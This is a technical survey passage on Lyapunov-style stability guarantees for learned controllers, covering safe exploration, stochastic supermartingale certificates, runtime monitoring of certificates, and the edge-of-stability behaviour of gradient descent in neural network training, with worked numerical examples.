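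### Rewards built from a control Lyapunov function

Instead of looking for a certificate after training, we can choose a cost whose optimal policy must be stable. Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, start from a known control Lyapunov function V and a known controller that reduces V by at least a fraction λ at every step. Training then uses the cost

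ℓ(x, u) = βV(x) + ρ·max(0, V(x⁺) − (1 − λ)V(x)),

where β and ρ are positive constants. The second term penalises actions that make V fall too slowly. The policy may still take them if they pay off later.

The proof compares the optimal policy with the known controller:

1. The known controller never pays the penalty, and V shrinks by at least the factor 1 − λ at each step. Its total discounted cost is therefore at most βV(x)/(1 − γ(1 − λ)), and the optimal cost J*(x) can't be higher.
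2. The cost of one step is at least βV(x), which is therefore at least (1 − γ(1 − λ))J*(x).
3. The Bellman equation gives γJ*(x⁺) = J*(x) − ℓ ≤ γ(1 − λ)J*(x), so J* also shrinks by at least the factor 1 − λ.

The argument works for every discount factor between 0 and 1, unlike the one for the cost x² + u². It also works with ρ = 0, so the theorem does not show that the penalty on slow decrease helps. Using V itself as the cost already makes the optimal policy stable, and any extra benefit of the penalty has to be tested experimentally.

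Designers usually add a penalty on large actions, which brings back the dependence on the discount factor. Olkin and colleagues' stability proof then requires the action penalty to be small enough relative to V and the discount factor γ to be high enough. For the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with V = x² and an action penalty of u², their condition can hold only for γ above 0.75.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the optimal policy. If the learned policy's action always differs from the optimal one by at most a fixed amount, the error acts as a bounded disturbance, and the state ends near the target. This bound is hard to establish because nobody knows the optimal policy for a complicated robot.

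Olkin and colleagues first solved the optimal-control problem numerically for a double integrator and a cart-pole, and the trajectories stayed within the predicted bounds. They then trained a double-integrator policy with PPO, and the trajectories from 2,000 sampled starts also stayed within the bound. They also trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation to follow a walking cycle. Starting from a standstill, the robot converged to the cycle, and its error at each footfall shrank. The theorem does not cover the humanoid test, because it applies only to an equilibrium and to dynamics without impacts.

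### Switching among stable controllers

A more restrictive approach lets the learner choose only among actions that are already safe. According to Long and colleagues, Perkins and Barto trained a program to switch among hand-designed stable controllers in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2002). If every controller reduces the same function V, V falls whichever one the program selects, so even random choices early in training keep the state inside its starting sublevel set.

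The controllers must share one Lyapunov function, because switching between controllers that are each stable can make the system unstable. Suppose one controller moves (x₁, x₂) to (2x₂, 0) and another moves it to (0, 2x₁). Either one alone brings every state to zero in two steps. If the program alternates between them, (0, 1) goes to (2, 0), then to (0, 4), and the displacement quadruples every two steps.

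When the given controllers share a Lyapunov function V, the stability guarantee does not depend on how well the program has learned. No value-function certificate provides this. But the program can learn only combinations of those controllers, and someone has to design V first.

### A different use of "Lyapunov function"

Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) also use the term in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, but for a bound on expected cost. Their setting is a constrained Markov decision process, in which a policy should minimise one cost while keeping the expected total of another, the constraint cost d(x), below a limit. The function L is nonnegative and must satisfy

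L(x) ≥ d(x) + (expected value of L at the next state).

Summing this inequality over a whole run shows that the expected total constraint cost is at most the value of L at the starting state. If that value is below the limit, the policy meets the constraint. The inequality is linear in the probabilities that the policy assigns to its actions, so an algorithm can impose it at every training update.

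Suppose a robot passes through three doorways and has a 2% chance of bumping into each frame. If each bump has a cost of 1, L is 0.06 before the first doorway, 0.04 before the second, 0.02 before the third and 0 after it. If the limit is an average of 0.1 bumps per run, the policy is acceptable, although the robot bumps into a frame in about 6% of runs.

The inequality resembles the undiscounted Bellman equation, but the result proves neither stability nor a bound on any single run. The constraint cost d is usually zero at most states, so L can stay constant while the robot moves anywhere among them. If d were positive everywhere except at an equilibrium, the inequality would limit how long the state could stay away from that equilibrium on average. Schoellig and colleagues list constrained decision processes as a source of soft constraints.

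### Exploration noise

PPO and SAC sample actions from a distribution during training. Afterwards, the operator typically uses the most likely action, which makes the policy deterministic. A stability proof for that policy does not cover training, when noise in the sampled actions disturbs the robot at every step.

The critic has also learned the cost of the noisy policy. For linear plants, *discounted infinite horizon lqr* (2017) shows that random pushes with variance s² in each state variable add a constant to the value function, equal to s²·γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of P's diagonal entries. In the scalar example with γ = 0.99, pushes with a standard deviation of only 0.1 raise J at the target from 0 to 4.19, which is almost the noise-free cost of starting at x = 1. Subtracting J(0) removes this constant in the linear case. In a nonlinear system, the noise's contribution varies with the state,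 so the subtraction may leave a function with the wrong shape.

If the noise continues during operation, J cannot fall on average everywhere. *Trajectory-Regularized Stochastic Optimal Control via KL Divergence* (2026) gives a continuous-time condition under which J changes at an average rate of at most −ηJ + d, for constants η > 0 and d ≥ 0. The condition requires the running cost to exceed the discount rate times J by a sufficient margin, up to a constant, much as in the deterministic case. J then tends to fall when it is above d/η, but the inequality does not imply convergence to the target.

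### Contact and impact

A foot striking the ground changes a robot's joint speeds almost instantly. The proof of the direct theorem uses the continuity of f, and the multi-step argument assumes bounded slopes, so neither applies directly to a model with impacts. V can also increase suddenly when the foot lands, even if V decreases throughout the swing.

One remedy is to prove that V falls by more between impacts than it rises at them. If an impact can multiply V by 1.5 and V falls by 2% at every time step without an impact, at least 21 of those time steps must separate two impacts. A robot that stumbles and puts its feet down twice in quick succession can violate this requirement. The stride-to-stride map used for gaits also avoids the problem, but it has no simple formula, and a verifier would have to bound a whole stride of simulated motion.

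### Missing measurements

Many policies receive an observation instead of the full state. For example, a mass on a line with position x₁ and velocity x₂ follows x₁⁺ = x₁ + hx₂ and x₂⁺ = x₂ + hu, where h is the time step and u is the action. If the policy receives only the position and uses u = −κx₁, the product of the closed loop's two eigenvalues is 1 + h²κ. For positive κ this product is greater than 1, so the loop is unstable, and for zero or negative κ at least one eigenvalue is 1 or more. No choice of κ makes the loop asymptotically stable, because the action needed at a given position depends on whether the mass is moving toward the target or away from it.

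A critic that receives only the position has the same problem. It assigns the same value to both situations although their future costs differ, so it cannot satisfy the Bellman equation on the full state. A policy that stores the previous position can stabilise the mass, but the stored position is then part of the state, like the memory of a camera-based policy.

### Errors in the value function

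The critic only approximates J. In the scalar example with γ = 1, the true J is 4.24x² and falls by 3.62x² a step. If the critic's output can be wrong by up to 0.1 at any state, it is certain to fall only where 3.62x² exceeds 0.2, which means |x| > 0.235. Closer to the target, the errors can hide the decrease. Errors that shrink in proportion to J do less harm. In this example, the critic's output could be wrong by up to 74% of J at every state and still fall at every step.

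A critic can be a valid certificate even if it predicts costs badly. If we know the dynamics, we can check the decrease condition on the critic's output, and a function that passes is a Lyapunov function. The check must cover the whole region because the critic is trained mainly on states that the policy visits.

Errors in J also matter when an algorithm uses J to choose the policy. Value iteration starts with a rough J, finds the best action for it, updates J and repeats. In the scalar example with γ = 1 and a start from J = 0, the first update gives J = x², whose best policy leaves the state unchanged. The second gives J = 3x², whose best policy halves the state at every step. Stopping after the first update would therefore lose asymptotic stability. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) addresses this with a stopping rule designed to secure both stability and near-optimal cost.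 *Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration* (Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues, 2019) analyses what happens when each update also contains approximation errors.

Discounting can make J less sensitive to some errors. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) uses J as a Lyapunov function for a controller with an imperfect model. In that setting, a smaller discount factor γ gives tighter bounds on how much J can change between nearby states, so J changes less when a state lands slightly off its predicted position. However, lowering γ also makes it harder to prove that J falls at all.

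## Working with unknown dynamics and random noise

A verifier proves an inequality about the equations it receives. If those equations misdescribe the machine, the proof is still correct, but it applies to a different system. Often nobody has exact equations, only recordings of states, actions and next states. We can then fit a model and prove that V decreases by more than the model's error could offset, or test the decrease condition on samples, which supports only a statistical claim. If the motion is random, we can require only that V decreases on average.

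### A margin for model error

Let f̂(x, π(x)) be the next state that the model predicts, let e(x) bound its distance from the true next state, and let L_V be a Lipschitz constant of V, which is a bound on its slope. As with the quadrotor's approximate model, V falls on the real system wherever the predicted decrease exceeds L_V·e(x):

V(f̂(x, π(x))) + L_V·e(x) < V(x).

Suppose the one-neuron loop is only a model, with an error of at most 0.1. For V = |x|, L_V is 1, and the inequality holds for |x| between 0.13 and 4.50, the same range as for a disturbance of 0.1. For V = x² on |x| ≤ 4.5, L_V is 9 and the margin is 0.9. The inequality then holds only for |x| between 1.07 and 4.49, so we can prove only that the state ends within 1.07 of zero. The model error is the same in both cases, but the second bound is weaker because it uses the steepest slope of V at every state. Computing a slope bound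 separately for each state removes most of this loss.

The slope argument for grid points also works without a model. Suppose we measure the next state, without noise, at 89 states spaced 0.1 apart from −4.4 to 4.4. Suppose we also know that the slope of the closed loop never exceeds 1.2 in magnitude, which the measurements alone cannot establish. Any state x in between is within 0.05 of a measured state, and its next state is within 0.06 of the measured next state. So |x| falls wherever the nearest measurement shows a fall of more than 0.11. Every measurement from 0.2 to 4.4 on either side of zero passes this test, which proves that every trajectory starting within 4.45 of zero ends within 0.15 of zero.

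### Gaussian-process bounds and safe exploration

A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value μ at each input together with a standard deviation σ, which is small near the data and large far from them. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, used one to learn the difference between a rough physical model and the true dynamics. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of the prediction for all states, actions and model updates at once. Their test at each point of a grid is

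V(μ(x, u)) + L_V·β·σ(x, u) < V(x) − L_Δ·τ.

Here every state is within τ of a grid point, and L_Δ bounds how fast the one-step change in V can vary with the state. In the example with 89 measurements, L_Δ·τ is 2.2 × 0.05 = 0.11. The certified region is the largest sublevel set in which every grid point passes.

This test also doesn't cover a region around the equilibrium. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that their initial policy already stabilises a small neighbourhood of it. A later policy must either take the same actions in that neighbourhood or have its own stability proof there.

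The program then enlarges the region by experiment:

1. It adjusts the policy to lower the predicted cost, with a penalty where the test fails.
2. It computes the largest certified sublevel set for the new policy.
3. It lists the pairs of state and action in that set whose worst-case next state is also in the set.
4. It tries the listed pair with the most uncertain outcome, adds the measurement to the data and repeats.

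More data shrink σ, and a smaller σ lets more grid points pass.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version, the probability is at least 1 − δ that, throughout all rounds, the certified region lies inside the true region of attraction and no experiment leaves the true region. If the program can reach every state in the certified region, it also eventually explores as much as a method that knows the next value of V to a chosen accuracy.

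The high-probability guarantee depends on several assumptions. The measurement noise must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the program must observe the full state. The unknown part of the dynamics must also have a norm below a known number B in the space of functions fixed by the Gaussian process's kernel. Roughly, B limits how large and how irregular that part can be. B cannot be determined from the data. The constant β increases with B, so if the chosen B is too small, the intervals may miss the true values however small δ is. The probability is over the noise in the measurements, not over separate runs of the machine, so an unlucky set of measurements can make the region wrong on every later run.

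In the experiment, a simulated pendulum had to stay upright with limited torque. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown but was still inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. However, Berkenkamp and colleagues set β = 2 because the theoretical intervals were too wide to be practical. The confidence level then applies to each state separately, and the probability that the test is right at all states at once is unknown. The grid also restricts the method to systems with few state variables.

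### Fitting a known list of terms

If we know which terms can appear in the equations, the data only have to determine their coefficients. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, write the dynamics as ẋ = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions and A is an unknown matrix. Noise-free measurements of x, u and ẋ determine A exactly if they are varied enough. They then train a neural policy and the Lyapunov function V together on the identified model. A satisfiability solver verifies the result away from the equilibrium, and linearisation covers the region near it.

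Two measurements are enough to identify the one-neuron plant with the terms x and u. State 1 with action 0 leads to 1.2, and state 2 with action −1 leads to 1.4, so the plant is 1.2x + u. This determines the motion even at unvisited states, but only if the list of terms is complete. Suppose the true plant also contains 0.01x³. The same two experiments then give 1.21 and 1.48, which 1.21x + 0.94u fits exactly. From x = 4 under the one-neuron policy, the fitted model gives a next state of 3.90, but the plant moves to 4.44. A third measurement would probably have exposed the error, because two coefficients cannot usually fit three results. Schoellig and colleagues give a similar warning about Bayesian versions of this fit, which become overconfident if the list of terms is wrong.

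Many matrices A fit noisy measurements, so Hu and colleagues derive conditions under which V decreases for all of them. If the data show only that the one-neuron plant multiplies x by a factor between 1.15 and 1.25, the earlier limit of 3.997 for a factor of 1.25 is safe for every plant in that range, and V = x² proves that x converges to exactly zero.

### What random samples prove

Suppose we can test the decrease condition at individual states but have no slope bound to extend the result to the states between them. If a fraction p of the states violates the condition, N independent random samples contain no violations with probability (1 − p)^N. For N = 10,000, this probability is 0.001 when p = 0.00069. So if we find no violations in 10,000 samples, we can say with 99.9% confidence that at most about 0.069% of the states violate the condition.

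Reducing the bound to one state in a million takes 6.9 million samples whether the system has two state variables or two hundred, which is sampling's great advantage over a grid. But the samples must be new, because any that training has already used to correct V are not independent evidence that the condition holds.

A small share of violating states does not imply a small share of failing trajectories. Consider, in polar coordinates,

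ṙ = −r(r − 0.8)², θ̇ = 1.

V = r² decreases along trajectories everywhere in the unit disc except at the centre and on the circle r = 0.8. The circle has no area, so a randomly sampled point has zero probability of landing on it. Yet every trajectory that starts outside the circle, a region covering 36% of the disc, approaches the circle and never gets inside.

Testing for a minimum rate of decrease helps. Here V̇ = −2(r − 0.8)²·V, so the condition V̇ < −0.02V fails for all r between 0.7 and 0.9. That ring covers 32% of the disc, and a handful of samples would almost certainly include a point in it.

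### Almost Lyapunov functions

V can rise for a while and still fall overall if the states that violate the decrease condition occupy a small enough volume and the system cannot stop or change too abruptly among them. *Almost Lyapunov Functions for Nonlinear Systems* (Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky, 2018) proves this for continuous time on a region c₁ ≤ V ≤ c₂. The result requires V̇ < −aV outside the bad set of violating states, V̇ < a·c₁ inside it, and no equilibrium anywhere in the region. If each connected piece of the bad set is small enough, trajectories that start slightly inside the outer boundary end slightly above c₁.

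The proof uses a tube around the trajectory. Because f and the gradient of V have bounded slopes, a state where V rises must have a ball of bad states around it. While V keeps rising, this ball sweeps out a tube that lies within the bad set. If the bad set is small, the tube must be short, and since the speed never falls below some minimum, the trajectory soon leaves. Without the minimum speed, the argument fails because the bad set could contain a second equilibrium, where a trajectory could stay forever.

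Liu and colleagues' example is a spiral that moves towards the origin, except in part of a disc of radius 0.01, where it moves outward. They apply the theorem to the ring between radii 0.7 and 1, which has an area of 1.60. The bad disc has an area of 0.00031, and the theorem tolerates about 0.00039. It proves that trajectories reach a radius of about 0.704. (From there the spiral is undisturbed, so they converge to zero.)

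Combining this theorem with random sampling is difficult. In the example, 10,000 clean samples would bound the bad area only at 0.0011, nearly three times the theorem's limit. About 29,000 clean samples would be enough, but with the actual bad disc we should expect five or six violations in that many samples. We would need roughly a million samples to show with 99.9% confidence that the bad area is below the limit. The theorem also requires bounds on the slopes and the speed, which Liu and colleagues calculated for this example from the equations.

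### A finite-sample guarantee for reinforcement learning

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, aim to prove stability from M recorded trajectories of T steps each, without a model. Their target is mean-square stability, which means that the average of ‖x‖² tends to zero. Let c(x) be ‖x‖², capped at a constant c̄. The function L must lie between α₁c and α₂c for positive constants α₁ and α₂. The test averages

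L(x⁺) − L(x) + α₃c(x)

over all recorded steps, with α₃ > 0, and requires the average to be at most −ε. If T is also at least ((α₂ + α₃)c̄/ε)^(1/(1−γ)), the theorem gives a lower bound on the probability of stability that rises with M and T. Here γ, between 0 and 1, describes how slowly the distribution of states settles. The theorem assumes that this distribution has a unique limit, that it approaches the limit at the rate given by γ, and that starting states cover a neighbourhood of zero.

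The theorem's two conditions, as printed, cannot both hold. The changes in L along a trajectory sum to L's final value minus its initial value. Since L is never negative and starts no higher than α₂c̄, its average fall over T steps is at most α₂c̄/T. An average change of −ε or less therefore requires T ≤ α₂c̄/ε, but the theorem requires T > α₂c̄/ε. A nonnegative function cannot keep falling by a fixed average amount, so longer trajectories make the test harder to pass.

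Han and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated cart-pole with M = 20, T = 250, ε = 0.0001 and c̄ = 1,000. With their other constants, the theorem would require trajectories of at least 150,000 steps rather than 250. In the plotted trajectories, the new algorithm brought the cart and pole to rest from several starts, while the standard algorithm REINFORCE left the cart off target and the pole oscillating. These results support the training method, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the resulting policy.

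### Decrease in expectation

If random noise acts at every step, V may rise after an unlucky push even when the controller works well. The decrease condition then applies to the average over the noise:

E[V(x⁺) | x] ≤ V(x),

where the left-hand side is the expected next value of V from state x. A random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value is a supermartingale. For a nonnegative supermartingale, Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever reaching a level λ to V(x₀)/λ. If V starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, over all future time.

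Suppose each step multiplies x by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. For V = |x|, the expected next value equals the present one, so a run that starts at 0.01 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 1. This bound is a probabilistic counterpart of Lyapunov stability. For V = √|x|, the expected value shrinks by 3.4% a step, which implies that x tends to zero with probability 1 (almost-sure convergence). Yet the expected value of x² grows by 25% a step because rare runs become very large, so the system is not mean-square stable. The term "stochastic stability" is therefore ambiguous unless the specific property is stated.

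In this example the noise vanishes at zero. If it does not, the state cannot settle there, and the Foster–Lyapunov condition is more suitable. It requires

E[V(x⁺) | x] ≤ V(x) − ε

outside some bounded set C, and a finite expected value inside it. Since V is nonnegative and loses at least ε a step on average, the expected time to reach C is at most V(x)/ε. The condition is partly named after F. G. Foster, who studied queues. *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites his paper alongside Harold Kushner's book *Stochastic Stability and Control*.

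For x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where w is Gaussian noise with variance 1, V = x² has an expected next value of 0.25x² + 1. When |x| > 2, V falls by at least 2 per step on average, so a state that starts at x = 10 takes at most 50 steps on average to reach |x| ≤ 2, and in practice far fewer.

### Why unbounded noise rules out permanent bounds

Gaussian noise is unbounded. In x⁺ = 0.5x + w, where w is Gaussian with mean zero and unit variance, |x| exceeds 5 at about one step in 67,000 in the long run, and it eventually exceeds any bound. It always returns below that bound, because each step halves the state before adding noise.

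The one-neuron loop has no such pull beyond 5. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, the state has at least a 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ chance of leaving the interval from −5 to 5 at each step, from anywhere inside it. The probability that it leaves within ten million steps is at least 99.6%, and it may never return. No choice of V can prove that the state stays inside forever, so a useful guarantee must include a time limit.

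If V can rise by at most d per step on average while the state is in the safe set, the probability that V reaches λ within N steps is at most (V(x₀) + N·d)/λ. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and V = x², d is 0.01. If the loop starts at zero, the probability that it reaches |x| = 4.9 within 100 steps is at most 1/24, or about 4%. The true probability is far smaller, and after about 2,400 steps the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 1. A V that rises more steeply near the edge can give a much better bound.

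### Neural supermartingales

Lechner and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks as supermartingales for stochastic control systems. The counterexample-guided loop is much like the one for an ordinary Lyapunov function, but the verifier must also bound an expected value. It can divide the noise into cells, take the largest possible V in each cell and average these values, weighted by each cell's probability.

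In the one-neuron loop at x = 1, with noise spread evenly between −0.3 and 0.3, the expected next value of x² is 0.222. Treating the noise range as one cell gives an upper bound of 0.545, and splitting it into six equal cells gives 0.268. If six noise variables each need six cells, the verifier must evaluate 46,656 cells for every piece of the state space. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) observes that existing discrete-time methods are mostly limited to low-dimensional systems because they partition the states, and sometimes the noise as well.

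That preprint trains certificates and controllers for continuous-time systems of the form dx = f(x)dt + g(x)dB, where B is Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. With one state variable, the expected rate of change of V is

V′(x)·f(x) + ½g(x)²·V″(x).

ReLU networks are unsuitable as V because the formula uses V's second derivative. For V = |x| and pure Brownian motion, the formula gives zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. But the expected value of |x| still grows, entirely because of the kink.

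Reinforcement learning may supply candidate certificates for random systems too. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) give a reward of 1 for each step spent in a target set and 0 elsewhere. Let J be the discounted value function of this reward, with discount factor γ, and let W = 1/(1 − γ) − J. For γ = 0.99, W is 9.56 when a robot is exactly ten steps from reaching a target it never leaves, and 8.65 one step later. W acts as a discounted count of the remaining steps and falls on average until the robot arrives. This works for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 because all the reward comes at the target, which is not true of value functions built from a cost on distance.

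The full result covers any requirement in linear temporal logic, a language for conditions such as "return to the charger again and again". It assumes that the policy already meets the requirement with probability 1, and that the expected time to reach the rewarded states is bounded wherever W must fall by a fixed amount. A learned W therefore still needs to be checked. Abate and colleagues ran such checks only on a small grid world, where they could compute the value function exactly.

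### From the simulator to the real machine

A certificate proved in a simulator depends on the simulator's dynamics and noise distribution. Worn tyres, a heavier load or a delayed motor changes the real system's dynamics, so the decrease condition may fail. A sampling bound has the same weakness because it bounds the share of violations in the simulator.

If the proof assumes a fixed bound on the model's error, one observation can refute that bound. For example, if the model predicts a next state of 0.44 with an error of at most 0.1, an accurate measurement of 0.60 shows that the bound is wrong. With random noise, a single rise in V does not refute the certificate, because some rises are normal. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a monitor that collects evidence over many steps by placing imaginary bets against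 the certificate.

The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. At each step it computes a score W, which is the change in V minus the allowed change, scaled so that it is never below −1. It then multiplies its wealth by 1 + λW, where λ is a stake between 0 and 1 chosen before the step. While the expected decrease condition holds, the expected score at each step is zero or less, so the wealth is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. A monitor that raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

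In Giacobbe and colleagues' example, a robot starts 10 units from its target and at each step either moves 0.01 units forward or slips 0.01 units back. The certificate is the robot's distance from the target, and its proof assumes a slip probability of 1/4. A monitor scores each slip as 3/4 and each forward step as −1/4. If slips become as common as forward steps, a monitor that bets all its capital at each step grows that capital by about 15% a step and typically raises the alarm after about 34 steps.

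The same bet loses about 7% a step while the certificate is valid. If the hill that causes the slips is 600 steps away, the wealth will be almost gone by the time the robot gets there. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore divide the capital among many accounts that start at different times, and some of the betting strategies give more weight to recent observations or nearby states. They report that this improves detection of local violations.

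An alarm does not mean that the robot will fail. If the slip probability rises to 0.4 on the hill, the robot violates the certificate's condition but still advances on average. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of safety, because the monitor observes only the states the robot visits and has no guaranteed detection time. Even with all its capital in a new account, the monitor needs nine slips in a row to reach a wealth of 100, so it cannot warn of a failure that takes fewer than nine steps.

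## Stability of the training process

The proofs so far concern a machine that a policy controls. For the training process that produces the policy, the state is instead the list of weights w. Gradient descent updates it by the rule

w(k+1) = w(k) − η∇L(w(k)),

where L is the training loss and η is the step size, or learning rate. The equilibria are the weights at which the gradient is zero.

Many training rules also store information from earlier steps, which is part of the state. Momentum keeps a running average of past gradients. Adam, a common optimiser for large models, keeps both this average and a running average of the squared gradients, and divides each weight's update by the square root of the second average. Adam's state is therefore about three times as long as the list of weights.

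### The loss as a Lyapunov function

If the steps are very small, gradient descent follows the gradient flow, ẇ = −∇L(w). By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

L̇ = ∇L·ẇ = −‖∇L‖²,

so it falls everywhere except at equilibria. If w* is a strict local minimum, meaning that L is larger at every other nearby point, then L(w) − L(w*) is a Lyapunov function and w* is stable. If there are also no other equilibria nearby, w* is asymptotically stable.

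Neural networks often fail these conditions because their minima form connected sets. The smallest example has two weights in series, with L = ½(ab − 1)². Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so after a small displacement that changes it, the weights converge to a neighbouring minimum instead of the original one. Each minimum is therefore stable but not asymptotically stable. ReLU networks have the same property, because doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. For such networks, the most we can hope to prove is convergence to the set of minima.

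A falling loss doesn't guarantee bounded weights. With L = ln(1 + e^(−w)), the loss for classifying a single example, w grows without bound, roughly like the logarithm of time. The global version of Lyapunov's theorem doesn't apply because it requires bounded sublevel sets, and those of L are unbounded.

A minimum that is not strict can be unstable. Absil and Kurdyka (2006), in *On the stable equilibrium points of gradient systems*, construct an example from the function

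f(x, y) = e^(−1/y²)·(y² + 1 + sin(1/y²)) / (1 + x²),

with f = 0 on the line y = 0. It has derivatives of every order, and the origin is a minimum because f is never negative. But the sine creates infinitely many barriers parallel to that line, ever closer to it. A trajectory that starts just above the line cannot cross the next barrier below. The factor 1/(1 + x²) meanwhile pushes x away from zero, so x grows without bound although f falls all the way. (The motion is absurdly slow. At y = 0.1 the exponential factor is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so no computer would ever show the escape.)

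Absil and Kurdyka also prove that if the loss is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, an equilibrium of the gradient flow is stable exactly when it is a local minimum. The proof uses Stanisław Łojasiewicz's inequality, ‖∇f‖ ≥ c·f^ρ, which holds near a minimum with value zero for some c > 0 and some ρ < 1. While the path from a starting point x₀ stays near the minimum, its length is therefore at most f(x₀)^(1−ρ)/(c(1 − ρ)). If x₀ is close to the minimum, f(x₀) is small, so the path is too short to go far. The theorem applies to a tanh network with squared error, because its loss is analytic, but not to a ReLU network, whose loss is not.

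### The largest stable step

With steps of finite size, stability also depends on the learning rate η. On the quadratic loss ½λw², the gradient is λw, so each step multiplies the weight w by 1 − ηλ. The weight converges to zero exactly when this factor is between −1 and 1, which for positive λ means η < 2/λ. With η = 0.01, the curvature λ must be below 200. Above that, each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side.

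With many weights, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes the curvature, and the limit applies to its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the limit with eigenvalues of 20 and 1. Gradient descent converges with a step size of 0.09, but a step size of 0.11 multiplies the first coordinate by −1.2 at each step, so it diverges.

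A falling loss over a few steps is not evidence that the step size is stable. With η = 0.11 and a starting point of (0.05, 1), the loss falls for four steps, from 0.525 to 0.304, and then rises without limit. It falls at first because the loss along the flat direction shrinks faster than the loss along the steep direction grows.

Momentum changes the limit, and Cohen and colleagues derive the new one for the two classical versions, Polyak's and Nesterov's. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive it for Adam in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*. For Adam, the limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam rescales the weights.

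| Optimiser | Limit on the sharpness | With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 200 |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 136 |
| Adam (preconditioned sharpness) | 2(1 + β)/((1 − β)η) | 3,800 |

Here β is the momentum parameter, which sets how slowly the influence of past gradients fades. With weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, 2/η in the first and last rows becomes 2/η minus the decay strength.

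### The edge of stability

As long as the sharpness stays below 2/η, each step of gradient descent lowers the loss, so the loss satisfies the decrease condition in discrete time. But Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that the sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η in networks trained with full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient from all the training data. They call this trend progressive sharpening. The sharpness then stayed at or slightly above 2/η, in a regime they call the edge of stability.

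In one experiment, a small tanh network was trained on 5,000 images with η = 0.01. When the sharpness passed 200, the weights began to oscillate along the steepest direction with growing amplitude, as the quadratic model predicts. After about 215 further steps, the loss spiked. It then came down again and continued to fall unevenly, whereas the quadratic model predicts divergence. In another run, the step size was reduced from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, and the sharpness immediately started rising towards 300 because the larger step size had been holding it down.

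Training can avoid the edge of stability if the step size is small enough, but it is then slow. For a standard VGG image classifier, the sharpness under gradient flow rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To remain stable throughout, the step size η would have to be below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. Training took 329 steps with η = 0.16, for which the stability threshold is a sharpness of 12.5.

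### Why training does not diverge

The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² shows how an oscillation can end itself. At a minimum, its sharpness is a² + b², so some minima are much sharper than others. Let r = ab − 1 be the error. One step of gradient descent changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra, and multiplying out gives

(a² − b²) → (a² − b²)·(1 − η²r²).

Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, but finite steps shrink it, and they shrink it faster when the error is larger. A smaller a² − b² leads to a flatter minimum. With η = 0.4, only minima with sharpness below 5 are stable. The next table follows a run that starts at (2.5, 0.41), next to a minimum that is too sharp to be stable. Its last column gives the sharpness of the minimum with the current value of a² − b².

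| Step | Error ab − 1 | Loss | Sharpness of that minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.0003 | 6.40 |
| 4 | 0.148 | 0.011 | 6.39 |
| 8 | 0.777 | 0.30 | 5.94 |
| 10 | 1.114 | 0.62 | 4.52 |
| 12 | 0.310 | 0.048 | 3.32 |
| 14 | 0.036 | 0.0006 | 3.28 |

The loss rises about two-thousandfold before the weights converge to a different minimum that is flat enough for the step size, so training succeeds even though the first minimum was unstable. The oscillation happens only once because nothing in this example makes the sharpness rise again. In a deep network, progressive sharpening continues, and Cohen and colleagues liken the edge of stability to an endless series of small oscillations like this one. Progressive sharpening is still unexplained.

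The same mechanism works for general losses, as Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain, building on earlier work by Damian. Suppose the weights are displaced by x along the steepest direction u from their average position w̄. Expanding the gradient one order further than usual gives

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS·u + ½x²∇S,

where S is the sharpness at w̄. The second term produces the oscillation. The third means that each step also descends on the sharpness itself, with a strength that grows as x². When the oscillation is large enough, it pushes the sharpness below 2/η, and then it dies down.

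The details of this cycle are often chaotic, so Cohen and Damian's group average over it. The displacement x averages to zero, but x² averages to some positive σ². The averaged weights then follow

ẇ = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S].

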